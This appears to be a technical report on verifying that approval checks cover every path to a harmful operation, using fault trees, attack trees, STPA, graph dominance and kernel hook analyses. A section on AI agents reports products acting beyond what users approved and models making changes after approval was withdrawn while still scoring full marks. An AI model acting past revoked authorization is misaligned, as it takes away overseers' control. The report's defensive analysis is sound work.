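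    - Someone deletes the backups that contain it.
    - The backups that contain it expire before anyone notices the loss.

Only the first of the six ways to remove a record uses the button that the company designed its approval step around. Most of the others are useful features that somebody asked for. The merge page combines the records of customers who signed up twice, and the import saves employees from typing in thousands of addresses. The designers of these features may never have heard of the rule about a second employee.

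An old backup's expiry is not a malfunction either, because people expect it in normal operation. Vesely and colleagues use a separate, house-shaped symbol for such events. The expiry contributes to the harm only if nobody has noticed the missing record. They would draw that condition in an ellipse beside the event to show what makes the expiry dangerous.

### Rules for drawing it

The NRC handbook's rules for fault trees grew out of practice. People at first thought of drawing a fault tree as an art, but they soon noticed that the successful trees all followed the same basic rules. Vesely and colleagues wrote these rules down partly because much of their training course material existed nowhere else in writing. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) called the NRC handbook the leading technical source on how to do fault tree analysis.

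Ground Rule I is to write each event as a fault, stating precisely what it is and when it occurs. For example, "A bulk import replaces the customer table, and the new table lacks the record" follows the rule because a reader can tell what happened and why it matters, while "Import error" does not. Vesely and colleagues expect such statements to be long and tell the analyst to draw a bigger box if the words don't fit.

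They use "fault" more broadly than "failure". In their example, a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because the attendant gave the command too soon. The bridge has not failed, because it is supposed to open on command, but its opening is still a fault. Most of the company's tree consists of faults like this. The import, the merge page and the purge can all work as their programmers intended and still lose a record, so a reviewer who looked only for things that break would miss most of the paths.

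Under Ground Rule II, the analyst asks whether each fault could consist of a component failing. If so, the analyst puts an OR gate beneath it and looks for three kinds of cause. A *primary* fault happens under conditions the component was built for, such as when a pressure tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure. A *secondary* fault happens under conditions beyond those, such as when excessive pressure bursts a sound tank. In a *command* fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because something else sent it a wrong signal. The purge has a command fault when someone shortens the retention period by mistake.

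If the fault could not be a component failure, the analyst looks for the smallest set of immediate causes that is both necessary and sufficient for it. This may require an AND gate, an OR gate or neither. The company's top event is this kind of fault because no single part of the system can fail in a way that amounts to a permanent loss.

Under the No Miracles Rule, if a component would pass the fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it does work normally. A reviewer can't cross out the bulk import just because it usually crashes on large files. If a component would *block* the fault by working normally, the tree can include the fault only together with something that defeats that component. This is how checks get into a fault tree. For example, an employee pressing Delete does not remove a record by itself, because the approval check blocks the command. A more detailed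 tree would therefore use AND to join the employee pressing Delete with the check letting the command through without an approval.

The two remaining rules guard against shortcuts. Under the Complete-the-Gate Rule, the analyst lists everything beneath an AND or OR before developing any entry further. Otherwise the reviewer is likely to spend the afternoon on the details of the Delete button's approval check and never get to the support script. Under the No Gate-to-Gate Rule, the analyst writes an event between every AND or OR and the next one down. An analyst who connects them directly may not fully understand what happens in between.

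Where to stop depends on what the tree is for, so no rule can fix it exactly. The company's tree stops at whole programs and the instructions people give them, so it leaves out bugs inside the programs, which a fuller tree would include. When analysts stop early because they lack information, or because the event hardly matters, Vesely and colleagues have them draw a diamond instead of the usual circle. If the AECL analysts had drawn their computer errors as diamonds, someone might have asked what caused them.

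### Attack trees: what someone would do on purpose

Fault trees were first used for equipment that fails by chance. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) applies the same structure to attackers. The top of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and the entries below are ways to achieve it. To open a safe, for example, an attacker could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly so that it is easy to open later. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which needs an AND because the attacker has to both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

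Schneier tells the analyst to build the tree by thinking of every attack on the goal, then every way of carrying out each attack, and so on down. The analyst then gives the tree to someone else, who adds whatever they can think of. This may go on for months, and Schneier admits that the analyst may still have forgotten an attack. Passing the tree around makes sense given the experiments in which people tested other people's ideas better than their own.

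Schneier's main addition is to put values on the entries, such as what each attack would cost. An AND costs the sum of its entries, because the attacker has to pay for all of them. An OR costs as much as its cheapest entry, because the attacker will choose that one, so protecting one path raises the cost only until another path is cheaper. In Schneier's example, which uses made-up figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, presumably because it is now cheaper to hire thugs to threaten that person.

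Schneier applied this to PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys. But his tree of ways to read someone's encrypted message included watching their screen while they read it and recording their keystrokes to get their passphrase, both much easier than breaking the encryption. Schneier compared using a longer key to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. The key was the part that users could see and measure, like the approval check at the company.

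The same exercise changes how the company's tree looks. A dishonest employee who wants a record to disappear would probably need an administrator's password to delete the backups, but could let them expire just by waiting. So the easiest attack may be to merge the record with another customer's, on a page the employee uses every day, and then say nothing for a month while the backups expire. An accidental loss goes unnoticed for 30 days through bad luck, but the employee can choose a record that nobody is likely to look at.

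The costs are estimates, and Schneier notes that they change as attacks get easier. A reviewer should therefore finish the tree before putting values on it, and keep the attacks that seem too expensive to matter. The owner of the safe might reasonably ignore an attack that costs more than the contents are worth, but if the reviewer leaves it off the tree, nobody will reconsider it when the cost falls.

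### STPA: who can give which commands

Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) because accidents can happen when every part works as intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software prevented the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane on the runway, from deploying in the air. The plane touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trigger, and the software kept the reversers shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the plane forward until it hit a highway embankment. No component had broken, but the software's safeguard against deploying the reversers in the air had contributed to the crash.

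STPA has four steps. First, the analyst states the losses and the dangerous conditions that lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of the system's *controllers*, the people and programs that give commands, with arrows down for commands and arrows up for the information that comes back. The third step is to work out how each command could lead to one of the dangerous conditions, and the fourth is to work out why that might happen.

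Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal some paths. Leveson and Thomas point out that a controller may be able to skip a level, as when pilots bypass the automatic brakes and brake by hand. If the company's reviewer draws the database at the bottom, with an arrow to it from everything that can give it a command, some arrows will bypass the approval step, including those from the support engineers' script and the nightly purge.

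In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas illustrate these with an aircraft's automatic brakes, and the same four apply to the company.

| How the command is unsafe | Automatic brakes | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The brakes don't engage on landing | Nobody orders a restore |
| Giving it causes the danger | The brakes engage during takeoff | An employee merges two different customers |
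| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The brakes engage too long after touchdown | The purge removes a customer who is still within the agreed retention period |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The brakes release before the plane has slowed enough | An import stops halfway, after emptying the table |

STPA adds most to the company's tree in the first row. The loss also depends on nobody restoring the record in time, which a reviewer listing ways to remove a record could miss because they naturally think of things people do. STPA makes the reviewer consider, for every command, what happens if nobody gives it. The last row adds that an import can lose a record that is in the new file if the program stops before reaching it.

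Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if the system already has a safeguard against it, just as the Delete button stays in the company's tree despite its approval check.

In the fourth step, the analyst works backward from each unsafe command to ask why a controller would give it. Often the controller's model of the system's state is wrong. Automatic brakes might release because the wheel speed briefly reads zero during a skid and the software registers the plane as stopped. An employee might merge a father's record with his son's because the page shows the same name and address for both and leaves out their dates of birth. A fault tree could include this explanation too, but an analyst who had written "employee merges two records" might easily stop there and blame the employee. STPA leads the analyst to examine the page, which the company can fix.

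The analyst also asks how the system could carry out a command wrongly, or act as though it had received one that nobody gave. To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask at each point how an adversary could cause the same thing, for instance by faking a command or blocking information that a controller relies on. They warn against simply listing causes such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power". The analyst should write out each scenario in full, because a list doesn't show how several causes combine.

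Leveson and Thomas claim that their four categories are provably complete, meaning that a command cannot be unsafe in any other way. Even if they are right, the categories cover only the commands in the diagram. An analyst can't draw a controller without knowing it exists, so if everyone has forgotten about the support script, it will be missing from the STPA diagram just as it would be from a fault tree.

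## How do you verify that each path is covered?

The company's tree lists six ways to remove a record and two ways to be left without a backup. For each path, the reviewer has to establish that a check must run before the harm and that the check is good enough to stop it. A simple search can settle whether a check must run, since that depends only on how the steps connect, but deciding whether the check is good enough takes more judgment.

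### One check on every path

It helps to treat the system as a graph, a set of steps joined by arrows. A step might be an employee opening the merge page or the database running a command, and an arrow leads from each step to every step that can follow it. Some steps are ordinary starting points, some are checks, and one is the guarded operation. An exception to a check is an arrow that bypasses the check. If the website skips the approval for managers, the graph needs an arrow from the Delete button straight to the delete command.

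Step A *dominates* step B if every path from a starting point to B passes through A. According to Cooper, Harvey and Kennedy, in *A Simple, Fast Dominance Algorithm*, Prosser introduced the idea in 1959 to prove that a programmer could safely reorder the steps of a program. A single check is enough to cover an operation exactly when the check dominates that operation. The approval check on the Delete button dominates the website's delete command but not the database's erasure, because the merge page also leads to the erasure.

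Prosser did not explain how to compute dominance. Lengauer and Tarjan (1979) describe a straightforward method that searches from the start for every step that can be reached without passing through A. A dominates every step the search does not reach.

A reviewer who wants to know where a single check *could* go can find all the steps that dominate the guarded operation. Every step dominates itself. Beyond that, a step dominates *n* only if it dominates every step *p* with an arrow leading directly to *n*:

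Dom(*n*) = {*n*} ∪ (the steps that appear in Dom(*p*) for every such *p*)

If there are several starting points, the reviewer adds one artificial step before them all. At the company, the approval check is in the set for the website's delete command but not in the sets for the merge page or the import, so it isn't in the set for the step where those routes meet. Apart from the erasure itself, the only real step left is the database receiving a command to remove the record, so a single check on all removals would have to go there.

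### Several checks together

Often no single check dominates the guarded operation, but several cover it between them. They do so if they form a *separating set*, meaning that every path to the harm passes through at least one of them. The reviewer can test this with one search:

1. Remove every step that is an adequate check, along with its arrows.
2. Start at the guarded operation and follow the arrows backward to the steps that lead directly to it.
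3. Do the same for each of those steps, marking steps along the way so as not to visit any of them twice.
4. Report any ordinary starting point the search reaches, with the route it took.

If the search reaches no starting point, the checks form a separating set. Otherwise, the route it found is an uncovered path, which the reviewer can give to whoever has to fix it.

Suppose the company has only its original approval check. The reviewer removes it and works backward from the erasure. The previous step is the command to the database, which six things can send. The search finds nothing before the website's delete command, because the approval check was the only step leading to it. An employee who has logged in as usual can still reach the merge page, so the search reports that route. It also reports the other four routes, which go through the import, the support script, the closing of a parent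 account and the retention setting.

The search visits each step and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows with the number of steps plus the number of arrows. For 10,000 steps and 50,000 arrows, that is about 60,000 small operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Checking the paths one at a time would be impractical, because a program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, even though its graph needs only a few dozen steps.

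Even finding the dominators of every step in a program is fast. Cooper and colleagues measured speeds of 50,000 to 200,000 steps per second on the computers of their day. Drawing a graph that matches the real system is the difficult part.

Searching forward from the starting points would give the same answer, but it would also explore everything employees can do that is unrelated to losing a record. Jha, Sheyner and Wing make this point about computer networks in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. Security teams used to draw by hand all the routes an intruder could take, which was impractical beyond about a hundred steps. Jha and colleagues automated the drawing with a program that works backward from the intruder's goal, so it never explores weaknesses irrelevant to that goal. They proved that the result contains every attack possible in their model of the network.

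### How few checks could be enough

There is a limit to how far a designer can reduce the number of checks. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the smallest number of steps whose removal cuts every path between two points equals the largest number of paths between them that share no step along the way. (The two points must not be directly connected, since there would then be no step to remove.)

All six paths to the erasure go through the command to the database, so one check on that command could be enough. If the paths had nothing in common, the company would need at least six checks.

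Menger's theorem gives the minimum number of checks needed to block every path, assuming a check could work at any step. But some steps are in another company's software, and others happen before it is known which record will be deleted. Excluding those steps can raise the minimum.

The problem also becomes harder when one measure removes arrows in several places. For example, repairing a weakness in a program blocks every attack that exploits it. Jha and colleagues showed that choosing the fewest measures to stop every attack is then equivalent to the *minimum hitting set* problem, where the task is to pick as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Here each set holds the weaknesses that one attack exploits. No known method solves all large cases quickly, so Jha and colleagues offer an approximate one, with a proven bound on how far its answer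 can be from the best. Checking whether a proposed set of measures stops every attack is still easy.

### Counting the ways to lose a record

The search follows one sequence of steps at a time, but the company loses a record for good only if the database removes it and no backup remains. To check combinations like this, the reviewer can go back to the fault tree. *CutSets for ETA and FTA* defines a *cut set* as a set of basic events that together cause the unwanted event. A cut set is *minimal* if, after removing any one event, the remaining events would no longer be enough to cause it.

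A standard procedure for finding cut sets, described in PTC's software documentation page *MOCUS*, starts at the top of the tree and replaces each event with the events beneath it. An AND gate adds all its inputs to the current list, because they all have to happen. An OR gate splits the list into several, one for each input. Finally, the procedure discards any list that contains every entry of another list.

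The company's top event is an AND, so the reviewer begins with one list of two items, "the database removes the record" and "no usable backup". There are six ways to remove a record, so the reviewer replaces this list with six, one for each way. Each of those then splits in two, because either someone deletes the backups or they expire. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 minimal cut sets. One of them is a mistaken merge followed by the backups expiring.

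A check breaks a cut set if it prevents at least one event in the set whenever no second employee has agreed. The table assumes that every check works.

| Checks on removing a record | Cut sets broken | Cut sets left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| Approval on the Delete button | 2 | 10 |
| Approval inside the database | 10 | 2 |
| Approval inside the database and on changes to the retention setting | 12 | 0 |
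| Six separate approvals, one for each way to remove a record | 12 | 0 |

The approval on the Delete button breaks only the two cut sets that involve the button. Moving the check into the database, so that the database refuses any removal without a second employee's approval, breaks ten. It misses two because the nightly purge has standing permission, as it may remove thousands of inactive customers in a night, too many to approve one by one.

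This exemption is reasonable as long as two employees agreed on the retention period, since they also agreed to the deletions that follow from it. But if one employee can shorten the period alone, the purge will delete records that nobody else agreed to lose. Adding a second approval check, on changes to the retention period, breaks the last two cut sets. In Menger's terms, the exemption created a second route to the erasure that shares no step with the first, so the minimum number of checks rose from one to two.

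Both the pair of checks and the six separate ones break all 12 cut sets, but the pair would handle later additions better. If a programmer adds a seventh way to remove records, the database check will cover it unless somebody exempts it. With separate approvals, the programmer has to remember to write another one. MITRE gives the example of a website whose developer puts an access check in every page that users are meant to open, but not in a shared file those pages rely on, so an attacker requests that file directly. MITRE recommends a single interface that performs the checks, with coding standards that require programmers to use it.

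Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to get one wrong. If each check independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that every check was correct would be about 74% with the six checks and about 90% with the two. But a mistake in the database check could reopen ten cut sets, while a mistake on the merge page would reopen only two.

The separate approvals do have the advantage of being close to the people making the decision. The merge page can show a second employee both customers side by side, while the database receives only a command to remove record 4711. The company can use both by collecting approvals on the pages and having the database reject any removal that lacks one. Then only the database check and the check on the setting have to be on every path.

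The reviewer could also break all 12 cut sets on the backup side, by preventing both backup failures. One check would require a second approval to delete backups. Another would compare each backup with the database before the backup expires, and keep any record that had disappeared from the database without approval. If the company protected both sides, it would lose a record only if a check failed on each side.

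The number of cut sets left shows how many still need to be broken, but it doesn't measure risk. Breaking 10 of 12 doesn't make the company 83% safe, because one of the remaining two may be the most likely, or the one a dishonest employee would choose. The number can also change when a single event defeats two safeguards. If an administrator's stolen password is enough both to get round the approval check and to delete the backups, the theft is a cut set by itself, and the harm no longer requires two separate failures.

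### When a check is on the path but doesn't cover it

In the counts so far, we have assumed that a check stops what it should. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out conditions for controlling AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out). It requires every route with an outside effect to reach the check, and it requires the authorization to be for the exact effect that the system is about to apply. A check can be on every path and still fail in at least five ways.

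A check may examine the wrong object. The Linux operating system contains function calls, known as hooks, to a security module that decides whether an operation may go ahead. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger wanted to verify that a hook ran before every sensitive operation (*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, 2002). They saw that following a variable through the code was not enough, because a program might have one file checked, put a different file in the same variable, and then operate on the unchecked file.

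The procedure in their section *Complete Mediation* therefore tracks the object as well as the path. For each variable, the reviewer finds where the program first gives it an object, where it checks that object and where it uses it. The reviewer then verifies that every route from the first assignment to a use contains a check, and that nothing replaces the object between the check and the use. If something does replace it, the reviewer starts again from the replacement.

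The company's database check could fail in a similar way. When an employee closes a parent account, the command names one record, but the database also removes the records of all the account's branches. If the check looks for approval only for the named record, the branch records are removed without approval. The check still dominates the erasure in the graph, but it covers only eight of the ten cut sets credited to it. Similarly, if an import asks for approval once and then removes 5,000 records in a loop, the check covers those removals only if the second employee saw all 5,000 records.

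An approval step can fail in many ways even when a product includes one. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, three AI agent products that ask a person to approve certain actions. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the person gave it. In one case, a user approved the command on the screen, and the product also ran arguments that the screen had hidden. In another, the user approved a run on one machine, and the product ran it on a different one. The study excluded cases where the product asked for no approval at all, so it can't show how common these faults are compared with missing checks.

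In the other five advisories, the check ran too early, and something changed afterwards. For example, a user approved running a script, and someone rewrote it before it ran. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The remedy is to check again in the same indivisible operation as the action being checked, so that nothing can happen in between.

Santos-Grueiro tested the difference with AI agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. After an agent had read its approval to publish, the experimenter silently withdrew the approval. One version of the publishing service checked only that the files were still the expected ones, and it published in all 12 runs by three of the models. The other two models never got as far as publishing. Another version checked the approval in the same operation as the publication, and it published none of the fixes whose approval had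 been withdrawn.

This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a permission that names the exact change, works once and soon expires. If somebody then withdraws the approval, the change can still go ahead until the permission expires.

A check can also run at the right time and on the right object but apply the wrong rule. The database might confirm that the person asking is allowed to edit customer records, but that doesn't show that anybody else agreed to the change. Zhang and colleagues note in *Complete Authorization* that an operation may need several different checks, all of which must occur on every path to it. They found this straightforward to verify once the requirements are known, but working out the requirements is difficult.

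Some wrong rules are hard to spot because each condition in them is right. Suppose someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. The version 7 approval is never withdrawn. If a check tests separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, the old approval meets the first condition and the new one meets the second. The check allows the change, although no live approval covers the current version. Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to meet every condition.

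Sometimes the check lacks the information needed to decide whether an action should be allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines popular frameworks for building AI agents, including LangChain. When the model calls a tool, the framework looks up the tool's name and usually confirms that the input has the right form. By default, it doesn't check the actual values against a policy. Such a check could confirm that "delete" is a real tool and that 4711 is a number, but not that anyone had agreed to delete record 4711.

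More checks of the same kind may not help. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), the guard on a scheduling agent examined each action separately, including its purpose, the source of its data and whether there was consent. It allowed all three actions in two situations that called for different treatment, and the agent offered a different appointment in each. The situations differed in how the actions related to each other, which a guard cannot detect by checking actions one at a time.

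Finally, a check may allow the operation when the check itself breaks. A programmer who doesn't want an outage to stop everybody's work may let the database delete a record when the approval service doesn't reply. Anyone who can overload the service can then delete records. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* warns that some agent frameworks let developers attach code that runs when the model uses a tool, but the tool runs without waiting for that code to approve the call. Santos-Grueiro's design refuses whenever evidence is missing, and reports these refusals separately from those caused by bad evidence. This means an outage can also block changes everyone agreed to, but that is usually better than risking a permanent loss, since the company can still delete the record tomorrow.

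### What a review should ask to see

After this work, a reviewer should be able to present the results in a table with one row per path. Each row lists the check that must run and the kind of evidence that it covers the path. "Argued" means someone has explained in words why the check covers the path. "Analysed" means someone has examined the code or the graph, for instance with the backward search, to establish that the check must run. "Tested" means someone has tried to cause the harm by that path. Halfway through the review, the company's table might look like this.

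| Way to remove a record | Check that must run | Evidence | Attempt without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete button | Database approval | Tested | Refused |
| Merging two customers | Database approval | Tested | Refused |
| Bulk import | Database approval | Analysed | The test file failed to load |
| Support script | Database approval | Argued | Not tried |
| Closing a parent account | Database approval | Tested | Branches' records removed |
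| Shortening the retention period | Approval on the setting | Analysed | Not tried |

Without the last two columns, the support script would look as safe as the Delete button, although the only evidence for the script's safety is an engineer's assurance that it has no special permission. The table also shows that closing a parent account is still uncovered.

Analysis and testing make up for each other's weaknesses. An analysis can cover every route in the graph, but the graph may not match the real system. A test uses the real system, or a copy of it, but shows only what happened on one attempt. For a serious harm, the reviewer should look for both in every row.

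A refused attempt is good evidence only if the check caused the refusal. The import in the table left the test record in place because the file was faulty, so that result doesn't show whether the approval was checked. One way to find out is to repeat the attempt with a valid approval and nothing else changed. If it now succeeds, the approval made the difference. Santos-Grueiro ran tasks this way, with and without a change in authority, and the protected services refused none of the valid changes in the clean runs.

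The reviewer also needs a record of effects that doesn't come from the guard. In the experiments, Santos-Grueiro determined whether each change was authorized by using the logs of the services that owned the approvals and made the changes, not the agents' accounts of their own actions.

Recording only the final result isn't enough either. Santos-Grueiro also ran three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent was due to make the change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the test's official scoring gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database with the expected one.

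The company therefore needs to compare the database's log of every record it removed with the approvals that second employees gave. Any removal without a matching approval happened through a path that the review missed or misjudged. Whoever writes the comparison should work from the company's rule rather than the guard's code, because a comparison that repeats a mistake in that code will miss the removals the mistake allowed. If the comparison runs every night, the company will usually have about four weeks to restore a missing record before the last backup containing it expires.

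## What has the method found in operating-system code?

A reviewer can list by hand six ways to remove a customer's record. An operating system has far too many paths for that, so researchers have written programs that search its source code for paths that no check covers. These programs have found real gaps but have also raised a great many false alarms. Several of the newer ones systematically miss some gaps because of how they decide what needs protecting.

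### Hooks placed by hand

The kernel, the core of an operating system, carries out programs' requests to use files, memory and the network. These requests are called *system calls*. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework lets an administrator load a security module to choose which access rules the Linux kernel enforces. LSM's developers put hooks, which are calls to that module, just before operations that need permission. For example, when a program asks to move to another position in an open file, the kernel finds the file, passes it to a hook, and stops the operation if the module refuses. The module can't check an operation if the developers forgot to put a hook before it.

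The developers put the hooks deeper in the code than the point where system calls enter the kernel, where they would have been easier to inspect. According to Zhang and colleagues, this improved speed and security but made it impractical to verify the hooks by hand. The group had already monitored a running kernel, which exposed some misplaced hooks, but only on paths that their test programs used.

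For their 2002 study, they analysed the source code, starting from the types of data they wanted to protect. These *controlled data types* included files, running tasks, network sockets, shared memory and inodes (the kernel's records of files on disk). A *controlled operation* was any read or write of a field in one of these objects. For each variable that held such an object, they used the procedure described earlier to test whether a hook checks the object on every route to its use and whether anything replaces the object after the check. They split this into seven steps, some covering the order of events inside the function with the hook and others covering chains of calls between functions.

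They automated most of this with CQUAL, a tool that lets programmers add their own labels to the types in a C program. Every controlled object began as "unchecked", and any function that performed a controlled operation on an object required it to be "checked". Code could pass a checked object where an unchecked one was accepted, but not the other way round.

CQUAL followed the labels from function to function. If an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one, CQUAL reported a type error, the same kind of error a compiler reports when a programmer supplies text where the program needs a number. Only a hook could change the label, so a type error meant that some path to the operation might have no hook.

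At the time, CQUAL required a variable to keep one label throughout a function. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a script that created a second variable after each hook, labelled it "checked", and used it in place of the original from that point on. This is valid only if the program can't skip the hook or jump back to code before it. They modified a compiler to test for both, and dealt with the few exceptions by hand.

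### 524 type errors and one working attack

The analysis covered four parts of Linux 2.4.9 and produced 524 type errors, 431 of them in networking. Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors into three kinds.

In the first kind of error, the kernel checked one variable and then used a related one. One of these errors led to a working attack on file locking, which programs use to keep others from changing a file at the same time. A program refers to its open files by number. Suppose an attacker's program opens its own file as number 3 and somebody else's file, which it may only read, as number 4. It then asks for a write lock on number 3. The kernel looks up the number and finds the attacker's own file, so the hook allows the lock.

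But the kernel then passed the locking function the number instead of the file it had checked, and that function looked the number up again. Between the two lookups, another part of the attacker's program could make number 3 refer to the other file, so the kernel would lock a file that the hook had not checked. The attacker could make the timing easier by forcing the kernel to wait for a piece of the program's memory. Login programs tried to lock a file that every user could read, so an attacker might have been able to interfere with other people's logins.

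Linux without LSM did not have this flaw, because its own validation came after the second lookup. The developers adopted a fix in later kernels. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem, since well-behaved programs don't switch files halfway through a request.

The second kind of error was an operation with no check. When a program maps a file into its memory, the kernel loads parts of the file as the program needs them, without calling a hook each time. The program can therefore keep reading the file after an administrator changes its permissions. LSM's developers replied that checking every read was optional and meant for files that programs had not mapped. They documented this limit, which users needed to know about.

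In the third kind, the kernel started the operation itself. For instance, when a program crashes, the kernel may save a copy of the program's memory to a file. The kernel ran a check when it created the file but not for each write, although it would have checked every write by a user's program.

Most of the 524 errors were false alarms. Many came from functions that needed no permission check because they only set up an object or counted how many programs were using it. Zhang and colleagues picked out 19 such functions by hand and removed them from the list of functions that required a check, which cut the errors to 126. Somebody has to review the 19 again whenever the kernel changes, since a function that is harmless in one version may do more in the next.

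The researchers were surprised to find only a couple of exploitable errors. The hooks may have been well placed, but CQUAL could also miss errors. When a program took an object out of a field in a larger structure, CQUAL could treat the object as checked. The study also left out global variables, though these made up less than 2% of the controlled objects.

A later study, *Applying Flow-sensitive CQUAL to Verify MINIX Authorization Check Placement* (Fraser, Petroni and Arbaugh, 2006), shows how easily a missing label can hide a missing check. It applied a newer version of CQUAL, in which labels could change partway through a function, to about 25,000 lines of MINIX, a small operating system. If the code assigned an unlabelled value to an unchecked variable, CQUAL no longer treated the variable as unchecked. When the variable then reached a function that required a checked object, CQUAL reported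 no error.

The tool ignores anything unlabelled, which at first made the team overlook an operation that sends signals to other programs. They called the tool "insecure by default" and proposed a version that would treat everything unlabelled as a possible problem, so that a forgotten label would cause a false alarm instead of hiding a gap.

Fraser and colleagues found one bug, another case of checking a file's name and then looking it up again. Nobody could exploit it yet, because it depended on a feature planned for the next release of MINIX. They noticed it while deciding where to put the labels, before CQUAL had reported anything, so some of the method's benefit evidently comes from having to write down what each operation needs.

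### Working out what needs protection

By version 4.18.5, released in 2018, Linux had 15.8 million lines of code and three overlapping systems of permission checks. One covers file permissions, another divides the administrator's powers into separate *capabilities*, and the third is LSM. No document listed which functions needed which checks, so *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) inferred these requirements from the code.

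The tool PeX started with 196 known checks and found 88 more functions that were wrappers around them. If a check dominated a call to some function anywhere in the kernel, meaning that every path to that call passed through the check, PeX treated the function as privileged. It then searched for other paths without the check from users' programs to the same function.

Even listing the paths was difficult, because the kernel often calls functions through stored addresses. This lets a file write, for example, run different code for different file systems. Matching each of the roughly 115,000 such calls to every function of the right type gave an average of 81,000 possible destinations per call, nearly all of them false. PeX also used the interface that a call went through, which reduced the average to 6.2. It could not resolve about 8% of the calls, so it may still have missed some paths.

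PeX produced 2,088 warnings. The kernel's developers received reports of 36 of them and confirmed 14. One concerned symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The usual system call for reading a link had its own LSM hook, but on the XFS file system, a program could also read one through a general-purpose call named `ioctl`, which had a different hook. Like the company's merge page, `ioctl` was a second interface to the same operation, so someone whose security policy allowed `ioctl` but not reading links could still read them.

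The developers disagreed about whether the XFS path needed the hook. Some thought it was enough that the path already required an administrator's capability. Zhang, Shen and colleagues sided with those who wanted the hook, because LSM is also meant to limit the damage from a program running with full administrator powers. The two sides agreed on the facts about the path but had different harms in mind.

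Another confirmed gap was in the random-number generator, which encryption software relies on. One path let a program without the normally required capability influence the kernel's estimate of how much randomness it had collected.

Some rejected reports show what can go wrong when a tool infers the rules. PeX found a check named `security_kernel_read_file` in front of a function that reads files, and reported two other places that lacked it. The developers replied that the check was only for loading firmware and kernel modules. The authors had found no documentation of this restriction and had seen the same check used for other files.

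### Fewer false alarms

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a tool called ACHyb and compared it with PeX on the same version of Linux. ACHyb traces how data from the checks relates to later calls, rather than relying mainly on the order in which functions run. In samples of 400 functions that each tool had marked as privileged, 83% of ACHyb's were correct, compared with 8% of PeX's. ACHyb also looks for paths on which a check denies permission but the operation still goes ahead.

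That analysis left 227 suspicious paths. ACHyb then ran the kernel with a large number of automatically varied system calls to check which paths a program could actually take. This reduced the list to 76 warnings, 22 of which Hu and colleagues counted as real. Kernel developers had already confirmed, or the PeX team had already reported, 15 of the 22. Hu and colleagues identified the other seven by inspecting the code themselves. They credited PeX with 14 real findings out of 2,088.

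At ten minutes each, a person would need about 13 hours to review 76 warnings and almost 350 to review 2,088. But the comparison is less precise than it looks. Hu and colleagues say they searched for new vulnerabilities only among the ACHyb warnings, so their count of 14 for PeX may be too low. It may also be slightly too high, because two of the 14 PeX reports that developers confirmed were about redundant checks, which leave no path uncovered. The count matches the confirmed reports in each of the three permission systems, so it seems to include those two.

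Running the kernel also reduces coverage. The test programs triggered only a little over 30% of the monitoring points that ACHyb inserted. ACHyb would have discarded a real gap on a path the programs never reached, along with the false alarms.

Developers had confirmed two of the seven new findings when the paper appeared. The paper's list marks the other five as "Ignored", but according to its text, the authors were still waiting for a reply. Either way, those five rested on the authors' judgment.

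Android has the same problem in the services that sit between its apps and its kernel. *ACMiner* (Gorski, Andow and colleagues, 2019) examined 4,004 *entry points*, the functions through which apps call those services, in Android 7.1.1. The tool, also called ACMiner, compared entry points within the same service. If almost every entry point with a certain group of checks also had another check, the tool flagged the exceptions.

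One function that tells the caller about restrictions on a user's account required special permission, but a nearly identical one did not, so anyone could use it to find out about the restrictions on other users. ACMiner flagged 246 entry points, and the researchers found vulnerabilities in 28. Google had rated two of the vulnerabilities as moderately severe when the paper appeared.

The most common cause of false alarms was that the functions did different things and so needed different checks. To keep the number of warnings low, the researchers also spent about 130 hours getting the tool to recognise permission checks, though they expected to reuse most of that work for other versions of Android.

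| Tool | Code | Reported | Judged real | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQUAL | Parts of Linux 2.4.9 | 524 type errors | 1 | 0.2% | A working attack |
| PeX | Linux 4.18.5 | 2,088 warnings | 14 | 0.7% | Developers' confirmation |
| ACHyb | Linux 4.18.5 | 76 warnings | 22 | 29% | 15 already confirmed or reported, 7 from the authors' inspection |
| ACMiner | Android 7.1.1 | 246 entry points | 28 | 11% | The authors' inspection |

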